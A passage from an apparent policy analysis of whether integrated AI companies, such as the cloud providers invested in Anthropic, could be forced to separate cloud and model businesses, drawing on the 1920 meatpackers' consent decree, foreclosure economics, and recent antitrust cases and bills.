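*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) is the source for Anthropic's minimum payments and yearly averages. Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the computing, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

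The three contracts are part of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on computing and infrastructure. Its computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, about 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue.

The terms of the suppliers' money also give them influence that a share register would not show. Google's further $20 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in computing contracts with third parties, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds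 to the debt.

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic but do not control it. Their shares are non-voting, and their agreements cap Google's holding at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each can waive its own cap. Anthropic's founders control the company through a special class of share, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The packers, by contrast, controlled the stockyards at issue, according to the government.

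The cap on Amazon's shares in Anthropic doesn't limit how much Amazon can gain from Anthropic's success, because Amazon also holds loans that the cap has kept from converting into shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its shares and loans at $238.7 billion in September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. At the share prices Amazon used, they equal roughly 3.5 billion shares. Anthropic's last private funding round implied about 16.4 billion shares in total, so Amazon's interest would be worth about a fifth of the company if all of it converted.

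The clouds also help to sell Claude on their online marketplaces, where businesses buy software through their cloud accounts. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The same three companies therefore supply much of what Anthropic needs and bring in much of its revenue. The Big Five had a similar position when they owned both stockyards and branch houses, except that rival packers did not sell their meat through the Big Five's branch houses.

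Anthropic is most exposed in its contract with SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI develops the competing Grok models. Zinner reports that the contract covers up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia chips, and that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it arrived in December 2026. That is more than its average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing within three months, but it would lose a contract whose yearly value Cape Fear Advisors calculate to be 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

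Microsoft's tie to OpenAI has loosened. Microsoft, which funded OpenAI, was at first its only cloud provider. According to Barnett, the companies replaced that exclusivity in January 2025 with a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the work before going elsewhere. They dropped the right in October 2025, when OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's computing. OpenAI now also buys computing from Amazon, one of Microsoft's largest cloud competitors. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed $248 billion of contracts with Amazon. OpenAI's part is about $138 billion.

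Outsiders have trouble seeing these ties. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Alphabet, Google's parent company, calls its largest AI customer of this kind "a private company". An AI order that, like the 1920 decree, required no regular reports would start with large gaps in the record.

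### When does it pay to cut off a rival?

Suppose a cloud owner makes $30 of profit on $100 of computing it sells to a rival lab. If the owner cuts the lab off, the lab loses $80 of sales. Some of the lab's customers switch to the cloud owner's model, on which the owner keeps 60 cents of every dollar.

If a quarter of the lost sales go to the owner, it gains $12 and loses $30, which is 60% of $50. If three quarters do, it gains $36 for the same loss, so refusal is profitable. The owner breaks even when it captures 62.5% of the lost sales. The table adds three variations.

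| Situation | Cost of refusing | Gain from refusing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner captures a quarter of the lost sales | $30 | $12 | –$18 |
| Owner captures three quarters | $30 | $36 | +$6 |
| The lab moves to another cloud at once and loses no sales | $30 | $0 | –$30 |
| Owner captures a quarter, but sells the freed computing to someone else at the same profit | $0 | $12 | +$12 |
| Owner captures three quarters, but owns a fifth of the lab | $39.60 | $36 | –$3.60 |

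The last row assumes that the lab also earned a 60% margin on the sales it lost. It therefore loses $48 of profit, and its part-owner bears a fifth of that, or $9.60. A stake in a rival makes the owner less likely to cut that rival off. It also gives the owner a reason to disadvantage other labs, because some of their customers would go to the lab it partly owns.

The market shares above allow a rough test. Suppose Google cut off Anthropic, and Anthropic's business customers spread themselves among the other suppliers in proportion to their present shares. Google has 20 of the remaining 68 percentage points, so it would capture about 29% of the lost sales. In the example, Google would gain $14 and lose $30. Amazon or Microsoft would do little better, even if it had all 23 points not held by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenAI would gain the most from Google's refusal.

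The danger of foreclosure is greatest when clouds are full. A cloud that has more orders than it can fill loses little by turning a lab away, and the lab will struggle to find capacity elsewhere. There were signs of a shortage in 2026. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the computing it rents from other companies was arriving late, according to Sean. MacDonald found a similar pattern in beef packing, where concentration did more harm once plants had no spare capacity.

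A cloud owner has other reasons to hesitate before cutting off a rival lab. Many customers choose its cloud partly for Claude or GPT and might leave without them. Other labs would also avoid depending on that cloud. An owner that wanted to favour its own model would probably give rivals slower service or later access to new chips instead, which would lose it less business and be harder to prove.

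### Two formal models

Besanson's model deals with this quieter kind of discrimination, one step further along the chain. A single company sells access to its AI model to the makers of applications, and also has an application of its own. It chooses how good a service each of them gets, for instance how fast the model answers. Poorer service for rivals sends some of their users to the company's own application, but it also drives some rivals away, and the company loses their fees. The difference in service that earns the company most is:

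gap = (1/γ) × { α · m · S · [(1 – S) + s] – p · ρ · η / q }

The first part in the braces is the company's gain from taking users from rivals. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, and with m, the company's profit margin on its own application. S is the market share of the company's application, and s is each rival's. The second part is the access fees the company loses. It grows with p, the price of access, and with η, which measures how strongly rivals react to poorer service. q is the quality rivals receive, ρ is the probability that a rival signs up, and γ is the cost of improving service. The company treats everyone alike when the two parts are equal.

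As in the cloud example, the formula implies that discrimination is profitable when the owner earns high profits on its own product, but not when rivals can easily leave. In a two-period extension, the company treats application makers well until they have built their products around its model, then gives them worse service.

Besanson applies the model to real companies, on a scale where service quality runs from 0 to 1, and estimates a gap of about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. The Google and OpenAI figures are too high to follow from the formula. For Google, Besanson sets α at 0.80, m at 0.40 and γ at 1. Market shares cannot exceed 100%, so the terms in S and s add up to at most one half, and the gain is at most 0.16 even before subtracting any lost fees. The same calculation gives at most about 0.19 for OpenAI. The paper calls its figures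 illustrative, and many of the inputs are judgments. The reasoning behind the formula is sound, but the ranking of the companies deserves little weight.

The model's main assumption is that there is one supplier. Besanson justifies this by arguing that a company that builds its product around one AI model depends in practice on its supplier, but concedes that software for switching between models weakens this dependence. With several suppliers, an application maker that got poor service from Google could move to Anthropic, and Google would lose the fees and gain fewer users.

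*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a merger between a model developer and a company that adapts its model for users is beneficial. In the paper's two-period economic model, only one developer's AI model is available in the first period, and a competing one arrives in the second. The adapting company learns as it works, which makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt later, but some of that knowledge may be useless with the competing model.

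A merger removes the fee that the adapting company paid for each use, so the company earns more from each extra user and puts more effort into the product. In the paper's numerical illustration, each unit of use brings in 5 and the higher fee is 2.5, so removing that fee doubles both what the company keeps per unit and its first-period effort. The merged company also commits to its own model, and gives up the newcomer's model even when that would be cheaper to adapt.

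The merger's effects depend on how much of the learning is specific to one model. When model-specific learning is strong, the merger raises the two companies' joint profit, consumer welfare and total welfare. When it is weak, the merger can lower all three, because the company gives up a better option for little in return. The harm is smaller if the merged company can still use the rival's model for some of its work.

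Neither model covers chips or clouds, so applying them there is an inference. The equivalent of model-specific learning would be the engineering needed to make a lab's software run well on a particular chip. If that work is hard to transfer to other chips, a lab and a chip designer might gain a lot from having one owner, as Google may have done with Gemini and its TPUs. If software moves easily between chips, common ownership saves less, and the lab loses the freedom to buy the best chip. Anthropic uses both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, which suggests that supporting more than one type is practical for a large lab.

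### Evidence from inquiries and contracts

In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between clouds and labs. Xu and colleagues note that it documented large differences in the partners' agreed shares, revenue rights, control and exclusivity. These differences matter for the models above because an exclusive contract ties a lab to one supplier, unlike an investment without exclusivity. The terms alone cannot show that any partnership shut out a competitor.

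Investigations of the cloud market in the United States, Europe and Asia have produced more direct complaints. Ramzanali lists opaque prices and high charges for customers who move their data to another cloud. These charges affect the third row of the foreclosure table, because a cloud provider can more safely impose bad terms on a lab that would have to pay heavily to leave.

Regulators have had less success with deals between clouds and labs. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and senior staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and licensed its technology. Barnett reports that British, German and EU regulators looked into the deal and that none took enforcement action.

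Evidence of unequal treatment is stronger between labs and application makers. Besides the Windsurf episode, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to about a dozen partners in April 2026. Besanson estimates that this left out 95% of its paying customers. Anthropic cited security because the model was unusually good at cyberattacks, and limiting access may have protected the public. But a lab with competing products could give the same reason for keeping its best model from rivals. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic gave its own coding tool better service than competing tools built on its models, but nobody had measured this systematically.

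Microsoft's behaviour is the best evidence that these companies may not shut out rivals. It had invested billions in OpenAI and could have kept competing models out of its office software, which had hundreds of millions of paying users. Instead, it began offering Claude in its Copilot products in September 2025 and extended this in March 2026. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, which gave Microsoft good reason to offer the models customers wanted.

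### Barnett's case for the partnerships

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that these ties are an efficient division of labour, because labs are good at inventing and large technology companies are good at supplying money and data centres. A frontier model costs billions of dollars before it earns anything. Venture capital funds may be unwilling to bear that risk, and a company without revenue can hardly sell shares to the public. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might still be a little-known startup, and Google would have faced one fewer competitor.

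Barnett also relies on an older argument that a company with a monopoly over one stage of a supply chain can already collect the full monopoly profit through the price it charges there. Buying the next stage adds nothing to that profit, so the company is more likely to be doing it to lower costs. Barnett accepts an exception where integration makes it harder for an equally efficient rival to enter. His example is Microsoft in the 1990s, which built its own browser into Windows and made deals that kept Netscape's browser from reaching users.

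Barnett sees no such danger in AI because the contracts are not exclusive. OpenAI has licensed its chatbot to Apple, rents computing from several clouds, and has sold its products to businesses for less than Microsoft charges for its own OpenAI-based tools. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett says anyone who wants to ban such partnerships has to show how else an independent lab could have raised the money as quickly.

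The history supports him on the early years. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew with money from the clouds and became their strongest competitors in models, which does not fit well with a strategy of shutting rivals out. His argument that the labs needed this money is weaker now. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it raised another $81.3 billion from the public. A lab with that much money no longer needs a cloud company to invest in it, though it still depends on the clouds as suppliers.

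Barnett's argument also relies mainly on exclusivity, but contracts can tie a lab to its suppliers in other ways. Anthropic may buy computing from anyone, but it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $34 billion a year on average even if it buys elsewhere. In return, it has secured computing for years ahead, which will give it an advantage if computing stays scarce, because much of the capacity will be unavailable to newcomers. If computing becomes much cheaper, Anthropic will have overpaid and new labs will benefit.

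### Did a small packer have fewer choices than a lab?

The government counted 28 of the 50 market stockyards as outside the Big Five's control, but a small packer had fewer choices than that number suggests. Its plant usually stood beside one yard, and hauling live cattle from another city cost money and made them lose weight. Auctions and direct purchases from farms were still too rare to help most small packers much. A small packer next to a yard that Armour owned probably had no good alternative unless it moved its plant.

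A lab can use a data centre a thousand miles away, because sending data costs much less than shipping cattle. Anthropic has arrangements with at least seven suppliers of computing: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Akamai, Nscale and CoreWeave. OpenAI has at least five. If one supplier refused to renew its contract, the lab could turn to the others, but it could not replace a large supplier within weeks, because someone would first have to build the data centres and buy the chips.

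The largest AI labs differ from the small packers, however, because suppliers compete for their business. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the AI computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Akamai's contract with Anthropic is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year, and that Nscale's is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Both suppliers depend more on Anthropic than it does on them. A new lab with a few hundred million dollars lacks that bargaining power, and the leading labs' long contracts reserve capacity into the 2030s. Small labs may therefore run short of computing capacity even if no cloud refuses to serve them.

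Labs also have fewer chip suppliers to choose from than cloud providers, and a lab that changes clouds often ends up renting the same Nvidia chips. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, supplies it with Nvidia chips. In that respect, Nvidia's position is closer to the stockyard owners' than any cloud's is, but its motives differ, since it sells no frontier model that would gain if a lab did badly. It does own stakes in both leading labs, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts its commitment to Anthropic alone at up to $10 billion. A lab that Nvidia turned away would have to look to Google or Amazon, which sell competing models, or to AMD, in which OpenAI has been buying a stake.

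## Could a US court or Congress order an AI company to separate these businesses?

Both have the power, but a court is unlikely to use it soon. Two judges who found that Google had broken antitrust law refused to break it up, and a third ruled against the government when it tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Congress could order a separation without proving that anyone broke the law. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a plan for Congress to do this, but nobody has introduced it as a bill. Whether the companies would agree to a consent decree, as the packers did, depends on how much they fear a court order or a new law.

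### What the government would have to prove

The Supreme Court set out the test for monopolisation in 1966, in a case against Grinnell, whose subsidiaries had 87% of the business of monitoring burglar and fire alarms from central stations. The government has to prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and that it gained or kept that power deliberately rather than through a better product, business skill or luck.

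The need to prove monopoly power would defeat most cases against the integrated AI companies. Courts rarely find monopoly power where a company has less than half of a market, and Amazon, the largest cloud provider, has about 27% of cloud spending. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two thirds, but US law does not treat three companies as one monopolist unless they have agreed to act together. The 1920 complaint avoided this problem by alleging such an agreement among the Big Five. The known complaints about the cloud providers concern how each treats its customers, so the government would need new evidence to allege an agreement among them.

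The AI companies with the largest market shares own less of the chain from chips to models. Nvidia leads in chips but sells no frontier model and has only a small cloud service. OpenAI had about three quarters of American chatbot users in late 2025, but it rents most of its computing from others. Even if a court found that either company was a monopolist, it could still have little to separate.

The second requirement is also hard to meet. In 2004 the Supreme Court threw out a suit accusing the telephone company Verizon of filling competitors' orders late or badly. It held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals, with narrow exceptions, and warned against making judges central planners who set the terms on which companies deal with each other. A cloud provider would most likely disadvantage a rival lab by giving it slower service or later access to new chips, which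 closely resembles what Verizon was accused of. In ruling for Verizon, the Court took into account that a regulator already enforced access to its network. Cloud providers have no such regulator, which might help the government, but it would be a weak basis for a break-up.

Merger law requires less proof. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids buying all or part of a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, so the government can win by showing that this harm is probable. The best precedent for AI is probably the case against the chemical company du Pont, which bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold paint and fabrics to the carmaker. The government sued in 1949. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake was likely to win du Pont orders that should have been open to other suppliers, and in 1961 it required du Pont to sell the shares.

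Google, Amazon and Microsoft likewise each own part of a large customer. But the Clayton Act exempts shares bought only as an investment, and Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic also buys computing from their competitors. Even if the government won, a court would most naturally order the shares sold, which would leave Google with its chips, its cloud and Gemini. The government has also lost recent cases against companies buying their suppliers. The Justice Department failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games publisher Activision in 2023.

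### The Microsoft appeal

In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by keeping Netscape's browser off new computers. But it threw out the break-up because the judge had held no hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy, had not explained the remedy adequately, and had based it partly on violations that the appeals court rejected.

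The appeals court also told the next judge to consider that past break-ups had mostly divided companies that had grown by merger, while Microsoft had always been a single company and might be harder to split. Before ordering a break-up, a judge should look for a clearer sign that the illegal conduct had created or preserved the company's dominance. Without one, an order to stop the conduct would normally be enough. The Justice Department gave up on the break-up in September 2001 and settled two months later.

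This requirement would make a packers-style order difficult to win at trial. The argument for making the packers sell their stockyards was that ownership gave them a reason and the means to mistreat rivals. Under the Microsoft ruling, a reason and the means are not enough. Even if a court found that Google's cloud had given a rival lab worse service, the government would still have to connect that treatment to a monopoly before it could expect a judge to order Google to sell its cloud business.

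### What judges did with Google and Meta

| Case | Break-up the government wanted | Result | Main reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Sale of the Chrome browser, and possibly of Android later | Refused, September 2025 | Google had not used either to carry out its illegal restraints | Both sides appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | Sale of the ad exchange and the publishers' ad server | Refused, September 2026 | Too complex, and rules on conduct could do the same job | Justice Department had left an appeal open |
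| Meta | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won, November 2025 | No monopoly at the time of the ruling | FTC appealing |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. He wrote in his remedy ruling, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), that the government "overreached" in asking for the divestiture of Chrome and Android, "which Google did not use to effect any illegal restraints". His reasoning is close to that of the Microsoft appeal, since Google broke the law through contracts and the remedy dealt with contracts. The order bars Google from signing exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, its Assistant or the Gemini app, and requires it to share some search data with qualified competitors. It lasts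 six years, though the government had asked for up to ten.

Mehta's order in the Google search case already regulates an AI product. He treated chatbots as a possible threat to Google's search engine and wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance to AI. A company with a proven monopoly in an older business may therefore be easier to restrain in AI than one without. But Mehta refused two measures much milder than separation. He would not make Google report its investments, because such reporting was unrelated to what it had done wrong, and he saw no legal or factual basis for barring it from favouring its own products.

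Google and the government have both appealed in the search case. The government wants the D.C. Circuit to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise use profits from its past conduct to pay to remain the default search engine, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its filing, which argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

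The advertising case was a better test of structural separation, because it concerned one company that owned successive stages of a supply chain. Google runs the server that websites use to sell advertising space (DFP), the exchange where the space is auctioned (AdX) and a tool that advertisers use to bid (AdWords). In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the server to the exchange. The US Department of Justice (2025) then argued in a brief that common control of all three was "the root of the evil", a phrase from the Grinnell case, and that only a sale would remove it. The packers' stockyards were similar, since each was a marketplace owned by one of its main users.

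On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected every structural proposal, including the sale of AdX and the publication of the server's auction software (Rijo 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Montoya (2026), a critic of the decision, lists her reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*. Brinkema thought a sale was too complex and believed that data sharing and links to rival exchanges would achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases. She objected that the government had not secured a buyer, and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. The government had also failed to show that Google's purchase of DoubleClick, the company the tools came from, was anticompetitive, so it could not rely on the tradition of undoing mergers.

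Instead, Google has to let its server work with other exchanges on the same terms as its own for six years, overseen by a monitor and a technical committee. The government had asked for fifteen years. In September the Justice Department praised these rules but left open an appeal of the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The European Commission, which examined the same conduct, said that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026), *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

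The FTC's case against Meta failed at an earlier stage, on whether Meta had a monopoly. The FTC sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which it had opposed at the time. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly, and that Meta did not have one because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it for users' time. Defending the ruling on appeal, Meta said that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case in October 2026.

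The market changed during the five years between the FTC's complaint and the ruling. That would be a more serious problem in AI, where even the largest clouds' market shares can shift by several points within a year. A company that dominated some part of AI when the government sued could plausibly show by the time of judgment that it no longer did.

### Should a finding of guilt lead to a break-up?

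The government has lost all three of its attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and its monopolisation trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies do not match the offences, because the judges found that Google had competed unfairly and then left it the means to do so again. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases.

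Evidence from the advertising case gives this argument some support. Montoya writes that when customers objected to one of Google's policies and Google withdrew it, Google repeatedly found another way to favour itself. A list of forbidden practices covers only those that somebody thought to include. The US Department of Justice pointed out in a later brief that the Supreme Court routinely approved divestiture in the years when it regularly heard monopolisation cases. In its 1961 du Pont ruling, the Court called divestiture simple, relatively easy to administer and sure.

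Mehta explained why a judge might hesitate to order a breakup. Judges usually decide what has already happened, he wrote, but a remedy requires them to predict what a market will do, and he claimed no expertise in search engines or AI. A breakup is also harder to undo than a conduct rule, which can lapse or be changed. Google raised a practical objection to breaking up its advertising system, which handles 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working for consumers", according to the statement in Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*.

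The complexity objection is serious, and it would be at least as serious for Google's chips and models, which its engineers design to fit each other. The lack of a committed buyer is a weaker objection. Interested companies testified in the advertising case but, like any careful buyer, would not commit before inspecting the business. A company can also spin off the separated business to its own shareholders, which requires no buyer.

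Mehta's point about prediction applies to both kinds of remedy. A judge who orders Google to share data is also predicting that the sharing will work, and then has to supervise it for years. The packers' divestiture was not simple or certain either. The packers complied with the decree thirteen years after signing it, and only after the Supreme Court had ruled on it three times.

As a compromise, a court could impose access rules on an AI company first and order a separation later if measured results were poor. The older United Shoe Machinery case suggests this approach. In 1953 a judge found that the company had monopolised shoemaking machines but refused to split it because it did nearly all its manufacturing in one plant. He imposed conduct rules and scheduled a review after ten years. The government later argued that the rules had not restored competition, and the Supreme Court held in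 1968 that a court could go further if the rules had failed. Cardozo's 1932 opinion in the packers' case had made it hard for a defendant to loosen a decree, but the Court distinguished that from a government request to strengthen one that had not worked. United Shoe soon agreed to sell part of its business. Mehta declined to include a contingent sale of Android in his order, so the government may have to argue for a contingent separation from the start.

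### Would an AI company sign what the packers signed?

In 1919 the packers risked a criminal trial, government ownership and perhaps a break-up of their meat business, which the government attempted in 1948. Signing the decree reduced all these risks.

The packers probably also had private lawsuits in mind. Since 1914 the Clayton Act has let anyone injured by an antitrust violation sue for three times their losses. A private plaintiff can use a government victory at trial as evidence, but not a consent judgment entered before any witness has testified. The packers' decree fell under this exception because the judge entered it on the day the government sued. A rancher who wanted damages from Armour would have had to prove the whole case without using the decree as evidence.

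Companies still have this incentive to settle. Publishers and competing advertising companies sued Google for damages after the 2025 ruling against it, and the prospect of similar suits would worry any AI company with a weak defence. But the other pressures to settle are much weaker now. Monopolisation cases against technology companies are civil, so executives don't risk prison. Google fought the government to judgment twice and kept every business, so a well-advised AI company would expect rules on conduct as the likely worst case. It would have little reason to give up its cloud business to avoid them.

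The government has more leverage when a company wants something from it, such as approval for a large merger. The company is usually working to a deadline and may accept conditions to meet it. If a cloud provider tried to buy a leading lab, officials could demand that it sell a competing model business or give up the purchase. That would stop new integration but would not affect what Google already owns.

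The Tunney Act of 1974 would also make a quiet settlement like Palmer's harder. The Justice Department must publish the decree for comment and describe the alleged violation, the alternatives it considered and the remedies still open to private plaintiffs. The defendant must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those between its trial lawyers and the Justice Department. Since 2004, the judge has also had to consider how clear the terms are, how the government will enforce them and how they will affect competitors.

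This process might have prevented some of the problems with the packers' decree. California Cooperative Canneries could have explained its contract with Armour before the judge signed, instead of two years later. A careful reader might also have noticed that nothing stopped a grocery company from buying a packer. Still, the judge can only accept or refuse the deal. In 1995 a judge rejected a settlement with Microsoft as too weak, and the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision because the judge had gone beyond the charges in the government's complaint. If the government accused a cloud provider only of unfair pricing, a judge could not refuse a settlement because it didn't require the company to sell its model business.

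The Tunney Act does not apply to the FTC, which can settle cases through its own orders after a shorter comment period. An AI company could therefore get a lighter review by settling with the FTC.

### Separation by statute

Congress can separate businesses because it objects to the combination, without a trial or proof that anyone broke the law. In 1906 it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced, and in 1933 it split deposit banking from the securities business. Both laws had gaps like the one that let Greyhound buy Armour. The Supreme Court decided in 1909 that a railroad could carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, because the company, not the railroad, owned the coal. The banking law barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities, and from the 1980s regulators let banks own firms that did a limited amount of securities business.

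The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Jayapal introduced in the House in 2021, was written to avoid such gaps. It would have made it illegal for the operator of a very large online platform to "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that sold through the platform, a business whose products the platform made its users buy, or any other business that created a conflict of interest. A conflict would have existed if owning the business gave the operator both the incentive and the ability to favour its own products or disadvantage rivals. The government would not have had to show that the operator had done so.

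A platform would have qualified if it had at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States, was a critical trading partner for other businesses, and belonged to a company worth more than $600 billion. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by one vote in June 2021, and the full House never voted on it.

The conflict-of-interest test fits a cloud provider with its own models quite well, and the words "beneficial interest" might cover a large minority stake such as Amazon's in Anthropic. But the drafters had shops, search engines and social networks in mind. A marketplace where a cloud provider sells other companies' models would probably count as an online platform, but renting out computing power might not, so Congress would need to write a new definition for AI.

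On 1 October 2026, Jayapal published an outline for a bill called the National AI Charter Act. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes two restrictions that closely resemble the packers' decree.

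- **A split along the supply chain.** A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. This corresponds to the sale of the stockyards.
- **A line-of-business ban.** A chartered AI company would have to stay out of search engines and social networks, and could not own a bank, a retailer or a drug maker, among other things. This corresponds to the grocery ban.

The framework would also forbid shared executive boards, exclusive bundling deals and companies holding stakes in each other. The ban on stakes would presumably force Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia to sell their shares in Anthropic. In answer to an interviewer's question at an event on 1 December, Jayapal said Amazon's cloud business would have to sell either its infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).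 Amazon's headquarters is in her district.

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's reasons for separation go beyond foreclosure. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that it would keep AI out of the internet platforms everyone uses, stop companies from training it on data they collect by tracking people, and let more responsible models emerge. Her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), adds that companies that do not comply would have to shut down. The 1920 decree also mixed its aims, and its grocery ban was less well justified than the rest.

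The framework does not define an AI company or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Jayapal's description of infrastructure seems to include both chips and clouds, so Google could apparently keep both its TPUs and its cloud if it gave up Gemini. A lab that bought its own chips or built its own data centre might break the rule, even though doing so would reduce its dependence on cloud providers. Meta would probably have to choose between Facebook and its Muse models, even though it sells no cloud service from which it could exclude anyone.

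A law that forces a sale can survive a court challenge. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok and required ByteDance, a Chinese company, to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. But the justification was national security, and the sale took about a year longer than the law allowed because President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. As with the packers, the deadline depended on whether the government wanted to enforce it.

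Congress has shown more interest in milder measures than in separation. In June 2026 Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced their bill on competition among online platforms, again over industry opposition (Roll Call, *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition*, 2026). The 2021 version was an access rule that would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on an AI bill, but its purpose is not separation (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Break-ups attract some support from both parties, and Hawley has joined Senator Elizabeth Warren on a break-up bill for health care (Warren press release, *Warren, Hawley Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Break Up Big Medicine*).

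Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Jayapal sits on the House committee that would consider her bill first. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a separation law is unlikely before 2029 without substantial Republican support. But the packers signed their decree while Congress was still holding hearings, and a bill that looked likely to pass might persuade an AI company to negotiate too.

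## What would a packers-style order for an AI company say, and what would it cost?

An order modelled on the 1920 decree would make an integrated AI company sell one of its businesses by a fixed date, stay out of that business afterwards, and keep supplying the sold business for some years. The reasoning behind the decree best supports separating the cloud business from the model lab, because rival labs rent computing from a company that competes with them. The main costs would be a second profit margin wherever computing suppliers face little competition, and less money for young labs. A court could not simply copy the decree, because one of its clauses would hurt the companies the new order was meant to protect.

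### The decree applied to one company

Suppose a company, Calder, designs AI chips, runs a large cloud, trains a frontier model in its own lab, and sells a chatbot and a coding tool built on that model. It also owns 10% of a rival lab in non-voting shares. Suppose Calder agrees to keep its chips and cloud and to sell its lab and applications as one company. Selling the lab and applications together is simpler because, as Ramzanali and Rajan note, many of the most popular chatbots run on a model from the same company.

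The table lists the main clauses of the decree, as the Supreme Court of the District of Columbia entered it, next to a literal version for Calder.

| Paragraph of the decree | Literal version for Calder | What would go wrong |
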